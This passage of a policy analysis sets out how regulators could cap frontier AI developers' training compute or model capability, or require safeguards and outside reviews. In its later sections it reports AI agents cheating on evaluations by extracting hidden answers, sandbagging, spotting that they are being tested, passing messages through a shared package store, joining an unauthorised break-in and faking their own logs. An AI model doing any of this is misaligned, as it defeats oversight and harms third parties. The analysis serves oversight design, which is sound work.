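The two methods rarely agree exactly. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two estimates in a pair differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so the true total in the example could be anywhere from about 2.2 × 10²⁶ to 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That margin is tolerable for a reporting threshold, but it would make disputes over a cap likely.

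An order could avoid much of the dispute by naming one method as decisive and requiring measured utilization rather than an assumed figure. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and does not reveal the model's design. The regulator could still use the other method as a check.

The order should also define what counts as an operation. Chips generally work faster with less precise numbers, and the Commission counts every floating-point operation the same regardless of precision. A cap should use the wording of California's threshold, which covers "integer or floating-point operations", so that a developer cannot escape it by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

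### The counting rules in three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, have nearly identical rules for counting training compute. Both include the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines are much more detailed.

| | EU AI Act and guidelines | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
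| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Training a larger model for use in distillation | Does not count | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Failed experiments | Do not count if they only taught staff something | No specific rule | No specific rule |
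| Runs under way | Developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Covers training that has started, based on the compute the developer intends to use | Covers training that has started |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The Legislature | The Commerce Department, which can only raise it |

SB 53 also counts "other material modifications" to an earlier model, without defining them. The FRONTIER Act refers instead to any other "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. This definition is poorly suited to counting compute, because releasing weights takes almost none and months of further training might not change how anyone uses the model. The Commission's general rule is better suited to a cap, because it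 counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

### One run, one model or one year

A cap on each training run is the easiest to explain but also the easiest to evade, because a developer could stop at the limit, save the weights and start a "new" run from them. To prevent this, the Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds on, including weights merged from several models. A cap on each model's cumulative compute could use the same rule. It would also work if developers moved from separate runs to continuous updating, which Erben and colleagues think may happen.

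A cap over a period, such as a year, covers all the company's training. If the cluster in the example trained models all year, it would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so an annual cap of 3.1 × 10²⁶ would allow one 90-day run. Inspectors could check an annual cap mainly from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without working out which experiment belonged to which model. But the cap would limit small, harmless models too, and the developer would have to separate training from the work its chips do for customers.

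A limit per model makes more sense when the danger comes from building a larger model. An annual limit is better for a company that is developing models faster than it can safely manage them. A regulator could use both, but each additional limit would give the regulator and the company more to argue about.

### Work outside the main run

A cap on training compute has to count reinforcement learning, including the compute used to generate the model's practice attempts. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on the move took 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the operations used to adjust the weights would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

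Language models do similar practice after their initial training. This later training once used a small part of the total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as its initial training. They put the share at about 20% for DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems. An order that covered only initial training would miss a growing share of the compute used to train models.

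The compute used to make synthetic data, which one model generates for training another, is harder to count. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude general-purpose synthetic data, because a company can reuse it for many models and outsiders may not know how much compute it took to produce. One data set they cite drew on 17 models, many with undisclosed compute use.

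The Commission's approach is safer for a cap, since a developer could otherwise shift much of its computing into data generation. But an order should drop the exemption for public data. The Commission exempts such data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data, but a capped company knows which data it generated itself. It could otherwise generate a data set, publish it and train on it, and the computing used to generate it would not count toward the cap.

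Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, raises a similar problem. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the original, usually larger, model. This makes sense for a threshold, because otherwise every small model distilled from a large one would cross it. Under a cap, though, a company could keep distilling abilities from a much larger model that it trained before the order. The regulator could address this by restricting training on the larger model's outputs, as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does for models under emergency orders, rather than by adding that model's compute to the count.

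The Commission also excludes exploratory research whose only benefit is teaching staff better methods. A per-model cap could also exclude a failed run, provided the developer deletes the weights so that it can't resume the run later. An annual cap should count failed runs, because inspectors would otherwise have to judge whether each failure was genuine. Neither cap should count safety tests or red-teaming, because counting them would give the developer a reason to test less.

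### Affiliates, foreign sites and runs under way

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include a developer's affiliates when measuring its revenue but do not mention them when counting compute. The omission matters little for a threshold that applies to a model. But a company could easily avoid a cap on its own compute by having a sister company or a contractor train the model, so the order should cover those companies too.

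The order can also bind the company wherever it trains, but checking a foreign site is harder. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. A regulator could require any training run above a certain size to take place at a site its inspectors can enter.

A cap needs separate terms for training runs already under way. Erben and colleagues think developers usually settle the details of a large run between a few days and two weeks before it starts, and that training then takes two to six months. An order that arrives after the start should require an immediate count of the compute used so far and state what happens when the run reaches the limit. If the model has already passed the limit, the regulator can still forbid further training and restrict the model's use.

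Under the FRONTIER Act, a change to the general threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after the Commerce Department published it. That is reasonable notice for a rule that applies to every developer. If a cap on one company had the same delay, the company could complete two 90-day training runs like the one in the example before the cap took effect.

A condition that dealt with these problems might read as follows:

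> The licensee, its affiliates and anyone training on their behalf must not train any model, at any site, beyond 1 × 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the operations used to produce any weights the model starts from, all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the generation of training data by the licensee or its affiliates, whether or not they keep or publish the data. It excludes safety testing. The licensee must pause training at 80% of the limit and report the count to the regulator before continuing.

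The pause at 80% is there because estimates are imprecise. It lets the regulator check the figures while the developer can still comply.

### Checking the developer's count

A regulator would normally start with the developer's own records. Companies already track their chips closely because training at this scale is so expensive. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute, training time and energy they used, and to give regulators this information on request. Inspectors should probably ask for averages across the cluster rather than a log for every chip. Erben and colleagues estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which would make individual logs very hard to use.

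Comparing the hardware and parameter estimates can expose a crude lie. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap between them as evidence of a violation, but a developer could exceed a cap by 50% without producing a gap nearly that large. Energy use provides a third estimate. However, all these figures may come from the developer, and a careful developer could make false numbers agree.

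Cloud providers can supply evidence from outside the company. They already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long in order to bill for them. These records give an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have used some chips for other work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stronger arrangement in which developers notify a government before a large run, and the provider confirms the notification before granting access to the chips. A provider that knew about a cap could then refuse to supply compute beyond it.

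The board considers this technically feasible, but governments would have to create the duty. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the speed of the cluster in the example, and cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reports from providers would be less useful if the developer owned its data centers, belonged to the same group as the provider, or divided its training among several providers.

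Inspectors could check a site with today's technology if the law gave them a right of entry. They could count the chips, examine how the developer had connected them, and compare its records with electricity meter readings. They could look for undeclared sites using satellite images, power consumption data and records of chip sales. Employees may be the best source of information, because a large secret run would need many of them. SB 53 protects certain AI workers who report violations of the law, and EU whistleblower rules cover violations of the AI Act.

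Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such investigations could reveal a hidden training run, but a developer that had found a more efficient training method would look equally suspicious. Unusually good test results are therefore a reason to inspect the developer's records but should not be treated as proof of a breach.

### Licenses built into chips

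Chips could eventually enforce a cap themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip performs certain operations only if it holds a valid digital license. The paper also discusses chips that could report how much compute a run used or limit how many other chips they connect to.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Together, these processors could certify that training a model took less than a stated amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. They could also halt a run that exceeds a set limit unless it has an unexpired license. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the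 secret keys it uses to sign its reports.

These hardware checks are still being researched. Some recent chips support confidential computing, which protects data during processing and allows limited checks, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their full design won't be secure until several technical problems are solved. O'Gara and colleagues call for more work on tamper resistance, privacy, and compatibility with different chips and networks. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether hardware checks could work between rival governments. The most optimistic thought that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

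A simpler option is to add tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing equipment. These devices could show how heavily the chips were being used and how they were communicating, but not what they were computing.

A domestic regulator does not need to wait for hardware checks. They are most valuable when the two sides cannot agree on an inspector, as in a treaty between rival powers. A domestic regulator knows where a licensed developer operates and can revoke its license. Records, reports from cloud providers and site visits should be enough to detect a large breach, though a breach of 10% or 20% could easily fall within the margin of error.

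### Why compute is an imperfect measure of capability

The main objection to compute caps is that regulators care about what a model can do, and training compute is only indirect evidence of that. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out several months earlier. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable. If a regulator had capped OpenAI's training compute at the amount used for GPT-4.5, the company could probably still have built GPT-5.

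Smaller models show the same problem. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by having it do more calculation before it replies, which a cap on training compute does not limit.

Training a language model with more compute reliably makes it better at predicting text. Compute is also a useful, though weaker, guide to a model's average performance across many tasks, but it is a poor guide to performance on any single task. That is a serious problem for a regulator worried about one ability, such as hacking, but less serious for one that wants to stop a careless company from building a much more powerful model of any kind.

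### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Even if compute were a perfect measure of capability today, a fixed cap would weaken as developers found more efficient ways to train. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Their estimate covers models up to 2023 and is very uncertain, ranging from roughly five to 14 months. Erben and colleagues explain that better evidence is scarce because experiments at the largest scales are so expensive.

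If training efficiency triples each year, a developer limited to 10²⁶ FLOP could do after one year what would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the order began, and after two years what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶. Over Ho and colleagues' full range, the two-year gain could be from about three to 28 times. A capped company might improve faster than average, because efficiency would be its main way to keep competing.

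At the same time, the cap would put the company at a growing commercial disadvantage. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If competitors kept up that pace, their largest runs would use 16 to 25 times as much compute after two years, while the capped company's would use the same amount as before. The company could fall further behind even as its models became more dangerous. A regulator could easily mistake its complaints about lost business for evidence that the cap was still containing the risk.

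One answer is to lower the cap on a schedule. To offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds each year, from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. But if efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the schedule would limit the company to weaker models than the regulator intended, and if it improved faster, the cap would be too loose. The order should therefore let the regulator revise the schedule when better estimates appear.

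General thresholds, by contrast, may need to rise. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP so that it singles out the most advanced models without overwhelming regulators. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its threshold but not lower it, even though the department would have to consider gains in efficiency, which can be a reason to lower it. California lawmakers dropped a plan to let the attorney general adjust which developers SB 53 covers and opted for annual recommendations to the Legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A cap meant to hold one company's models at a certain level of ability should therefore be set and updated separately from the general threshold.

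A short cap needs no schedule for lowering it, because if efficiency triples each year, the company could do only about 1.7 times as much with the same compute after six months. Compute caps are therefore best suited to temporary use, such as while a developer repairs its security or an outside team investigates a failure.

For a longer restriction, the regulator should pair the cap with tests at set points during training. The cap would limit the size of the run from the first day, and the tests could reveal a dangerous ability that appeared below the limit. If a model did badly on a safety test at half the permitted compute, the regulator could stop the run there.

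## Capping capability

A capability cap restricts a developer according to what its model can do, so it can catch gains that a compute cap misses. Many of the advances of 2025 came mostly without larger training runs, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. But a model's ability is harder to measure than chips are to count. Testers can only estimate it, and their estimates for the latest models vary enormously depending on how they run and score the test.

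### Limits on training, internal use and release

A regulator could apply the cap at three points. A training cap makes the developer stop training a model once a test result passes a stated level. An internal-use cap lets the developer finish the model but bars its staff from using it, for instance to write code or run experiments. A release cap lets staff use the model but keeps it from customers and the public.

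A release cap burdens the developer least during development, but it would not cover some of the most important uses of AI. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, and that the AI systems responsible were unreleased internal models. A release cap would not have affected those models.

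An internal-use cap would restrict how a company's own staff use a model, but it needs an exception for testing and safety repairs, or nobody could find out whether a repair had worked. The regulator would also need access logs, because outsiders can't see what staff do on the company's servers.

A training cap goes furthest because it stops the developer from creating more capable weights that someone could steal. But the checkpoint that failed the test would still exist. The order should state how securely the developer must store it and whether the developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and train it differently.

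### Testing at checkpoints

A developer can plan the compute for a training run in advance, but it learns what the model can do only after some of the training. Forecasts are not reliable enough to replace tests. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted the longest "50% time horizon" that any model would reach by the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes about half the time. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours, and her median guess for December was 24 hours.

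METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecasts much too conservative by March 5. A regulator who had set a 24-hour cap in January, expecting it to matter only at the end of the year, might have had to enforce it within months.

Checkpoint testing could begin before the run, when testers would measure the developer's best existing model. The order would list the points at which they test the new one, perhaps after each fifth of the planned compute and each major stage of reinforcement learning. At each point, the developer would give the testers a copy of the latest checkpoint. An unfinished model may be poor at following instructions or using tools, so the developer would first give the copy brief extra training. Without it, the test would understate what the finished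 model could do.

The order also needs a warning level below the cap, because a model can pass the cap between two tests. If the model's time horizon could double from one checkpoint to the next, a 24-hour cap needs a 12-hour warning level. Training could continue during testing, but only until the next checkpoint, so that expensive chips don't sit idle and the model doesn't advance too far beyond the last tested version.

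Not every checkpoint needs a full assessment. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its earlier finding that modest further development of GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying. It then checked whether the new model was a modest step, with no important changes to its design, its training incentives or what it could access. A regulator could similarly use short tests while a training run goes as expected, and require a full assessment after a surprising score or a change in training method.

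### Choosing the test and its version

The test should measure the danger that led to the order. If a developer's agents broke into another company's computers, the test should measure hacking ability, and a general benchmark would be a poor substitute.

Even tests of similar work can produce very different results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. On METR's software tasks, an OpenAI model had reached a 50% success rate in June at a task length of more than 11 hours for a person, even under the strictest scoring.

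Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such figures that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, partly because their designers choose tasks that a computer can mark. METR has since added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's criticism matters a lot for a cap on automated research, but less for one on hacking, because an attacker can easily tell whether a break-in has worked.

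According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has suggested a different yardstick for the pace of development, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text during its initial training. A developer can calculate it at any checkpoint, and the result does not depend on what tools the model has. But it would miss gains from later training, and it reveals little about any particular ability.

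Once the regulator has chosen a test, it must name the version in the order, because a new version can give the same model a different score. METR (2026) reported that when it changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Before adopting a new version, the regulator should run both versions on the same model and adjust the cap for any difference in the results.

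It also needs to set the level carefully, because task length in hours is not an even scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The systems found it much easier to go from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

### How a model could meet and break a 24-hour cap

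In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

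If OpenAI had been under a 24-hour cap, whether it complied would have depended on how METR scored the cheating and which party had the burden of proof. In the table, a party proves its case only if the whole 95% confidence interval, the range METR considers plausible, falls on that party's side of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | If only the estimate counts | If the regulator must prove a breach | If the developer must prove compliance |
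|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Cap met | Cap met | Cap broken |
| Thrown out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Cap broken | Cap met | Cap broken |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cap broken | Unclear | Cap broken |

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible way for experts to judge a model, but it would be hard to defend as proof that a company had broken a numerical limit.

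METR's usual scoring rule, which counts cheating as failure, would also work badly in a cap. A model that cheats more gets a lower score, so the developer has less reason to fix the cheating. Counting cheating as success would overstate the model's ability, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. The regulator could instead require the testers to close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks, and bar further training until they finish.

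Like GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide interval, which METR put at 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that to locate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

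### Tools, effort and attempts

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects it to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for the model with a standard harness, which lets it keep notes as it plays. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for preserving its reasoning and condensing long conversations, and that run cost about $7,000 less.

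If a regulator had capped the ARC-AGI-3 score at 80%, Astra would have complied at every reasoning setting in the standard harness and exceeded the cap at every setting in the harness with OpenAI's features, where it scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. These puzzles don't measure a danger, but scores on a hacking test could depend on the harness in the same way.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and now publishes both results. A safety cap has a different purpose, so testers should use the best tools available to the developer's staff or customers. They should also try several reasoning effort settings and count the highest score, because more effort doesn't always help. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with low reasoning.

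The number of attempts matters most when one success is enough to cause harm. If a model breaks into a system on 5% of its attempts and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An average score of 5% would make that model look fairly safe. The order should set the number of attempts and a spending limit to match what a determined attacker could afford.

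The license condition should also name testers who are independent of the developer and require them to test on time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its public tracker may cover a model late or skip it, so a regulator could not just wait for a published score. If the developer disputes a result, another team could repeat the test under the same terms within a fixed period, perhaps ten days. The developer should not train the model further during that period, especially if the records show the model completing a dangerous task.

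### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may have set it up badly. Researchers call this under-elicitation. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tripled when it turned on the features for keeping reasoning and condensing conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI wanted a high score and still got only a third of what the model could reach. A developer under a capability cap would want a low score, so it would have little reason to look for the missing settings.

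A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments in 2025, some models deliberately gave wrong answers after reading that a high score would prevent their release. A capability cap creates the same situation. Other work that year found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, and in June 2026 METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about being in an evaluation.

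Testers can look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but some planning may never appear there. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, can do half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes on this measure by 2028.

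METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehavior partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. If a later model behaved much better, it might be safer or might have learned to avoid detection, and METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot tell which. Telling them apart would require deep access to the company's internal systems. A regulator could therefore treat a clean high score as enough to apply the cap, but accept a low score only if the testers show how hard they tried to raise it. For example, the testers could train a copy of the model on similar tasks and compare the copy's results with what staff have seen the original do at work.

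### The thresholds in company safety policies

OpenAI and Anthropic already use capability thresholds in their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 version, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's partial pause of August 7, 2026, was a response to the possibility that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI also announced that month that it would rewrite its safety rules.

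Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also be met if the pace of AI progress doubles, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains as two years of normal progress in one year. For the doubling to count, AI's own work must plausibly account for much of it, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

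Anthropic reworded this definition after readers pointed out that an earlier version could refer either to overall progress in AI or to the productivity of researchers. In informal polls and interviews with METR, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR's figure for overall progress was only 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

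Even with the clearer wording, experts disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company said in August that it had not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought after reading METR's findings that Anthropic had.

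On November 10, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. These statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on expectations as well as observations. That makes sense for a warning system, since by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished.

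However, outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could help other companies speed up. A regulator could deal with that concern by reading the evidence in confidence and publishing its reasons.

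Crossing the line commits Anthropic to more safeguards. It plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from both staff and AI systems, test its models' alignment more systematically, and report on its progress. None of these steps would stop training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current policy has separate, stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. A license condition would apply whether or not the company was willing to act alone, though unlicensed foreign competitors would be free to continue.

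### Halting work or requiring safeguards

A regulator could write a cap that halts work at a certain capability level, or one that requires new safeguards. A halt is the better choice when nobody knows how to control the danger, or when the developer has repeatedly neglected the safeguards it already has. But a developer facing a halt would push for favorable scoring and have good reason to test its models as weakly as the order allowed.

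A mistaken result does much less damage if the cap requires safeguards rather than a halt, because unnecessarily tight security costs a developer far less than an unnecessary halt. A regulator can therefore require safeguards earlier and on weaker evidence, including a credible forecast. However, the developer may keep building stronger models while its safeguards fall behind.

One order could do both by using the margin of error. The developer would have to add safeguards once the top of the interval passed the cap, and stop once the bottom passed it. It would also have to stop if it missed the deadline for adding the safeguards. With a 24-hour cap, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered safeguards but not a halt, whether METR counted the cheating as failure or excluded those attempts.

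This rule would fail if the tests became too easy, because a very capable model's interval could then be so wide that its lower end never reached the cap. The order should therefore require the developer to pay for harder tests when the existing ones can no longer find a model's limit, and to pause training at the next checkpoint until the harder tests are ready.

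## Added safeguards and mandatory outside testing

A regulator can let a developer keep training models of any size if the developer protects them better or lets outsiders examine its work. These conditions usually burden the developer less than a cap would, but they also make it easier to appear compliant without making the required improvements. An inspector cannot check compliance with an order simply to "improve security", and testers may miss an important fault if the developer chooses them and decides what they can see.

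### Safeguards an inspector can check

A safeguard condition should be specific enough that an inspector could find the developer in breach of it. For example:

| Safeguard | What the condition could require | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | No more than 30 named employees can read the weights, and two people must approve each copy | Access logs, an inventory of copies, and the results of a break-in attempt by a hired team |
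| Containment during testing | Test agents cannot reach the internet or any service where other agents can leave data | Network records, and an outside team's attempts to get out after each major change |
| Monitoring of agents | Software checks every agent's actions, and staff review serious alerts within an hour | The share of planted misbehavior that the monitors catch, and staff response times |
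| Limits on risky functions | Only approved users can run a model without its hacking safeguards | A register of exemptions, and test accounts that try to get around the limit |

A limit on how much data can leave the training cluster would also help protect the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If only 20 gigabytes a day could leave the cluster, a thief would need 100 days to copy the model over the network, which would give the company time to notice.

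The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why containment terms need to be drafted carefully. OpenAI meant to isolate its test agents from one another, but they shared an internal store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used the store as a message board by creating folders whose names contained their messages. A license condition that banned only internet access would not have covered this communication.

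Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although all the ones it noticed were small tests. The developer should therefore keep its logs somewhere the agents can't alter them.

Planting misbehavior is a better test of monitoring than counting alerts, because a month without alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed everything. According to METR's *Updates*, METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems early in 2026, and a later team spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Monitoring should also cover training, because OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May.

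Limits on risky functions need to apply to a company's own staff as well as its customers. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block hacking requests because it was testing hacking ability. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Testers sometimes have good reason to turn them off, so a license condition could allow this if the developer records who approved each exemption, why, and when it ends.

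### Skilled person reviews in the UK

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA can require a report on a firm from an outside "skilled person", such as an accountant, a lawyer or a technology specialist. The FCA used this power 31 times in 2025/26. Twelve of the reviews concerned financial crime, and only one concerned technology and information management.

The firm appointed the reviewer in 26 of those cases, and the FCA did so in the other five. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* reports eight more between April and June 2026, and firms appointed the reviewers in all eight. The FCA must approve a firm's choice, and it always sets the review's scope.

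The firm pays for the review. The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost an average of £2.5 million, but narrower ones can cost much less. Three reviews in the insurance sector cost an average of about £208,000, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026).

Under the FCA's *SUP 5.4 Appointment and reporting process*, the agency considers whether a proposed reviewer has the right skills, can finish on time and is independent enough of the firm. For example, a consultant who helped design a computer system may not be the right person to judge it. The FCA can still accept someone who has worked for the firm before, including its auditor, if this saves money.

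A reviewer appointed by the firm normally reports through the firm, which can usually comment in writing before the FCA receives the report. The firm could use this chance to soften the findings, but the FCA's *SUP 5.5 Duties of firms* makes that harder to hide. It requires the contract to let the reviewer tell the FCA directly about a suspected serious breach, and the firm must waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. The FCA can also ask for every draft the firm saw. The firm must give the reviewer access to its records, and its suppliers have a duty to help. A similar duty on cloud providers would let an AI tester check a developer's account of its training runs.

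The report gives the FCA evidence on which to base a restriction, as in the earlier case where a firm stopped taking new customers after a critical review, but it does not itself order the firm to change anything. Under these rules, the report goes to the regulator, not to the public. An AI regulator would have more reason to publish such reports, because other developers may have the same fault.

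### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is probably the closest thing so far to a section 166 review of an AI developer, but OpenAI took part voluntarily. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the evidence.

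On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a fuller set. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The team also questioned nine researchers.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible hacking tasks, so the agents looked for ways to fool the software that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but joined because they thought it would help the group.

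OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed with METR on the seven questions. Those questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. A regulator deciding what to require of the company would need answers to all three.

METR also didn't investigate whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is only an allegation, but it shows how much a company could leave out of an investigation if it helped choose the questions.

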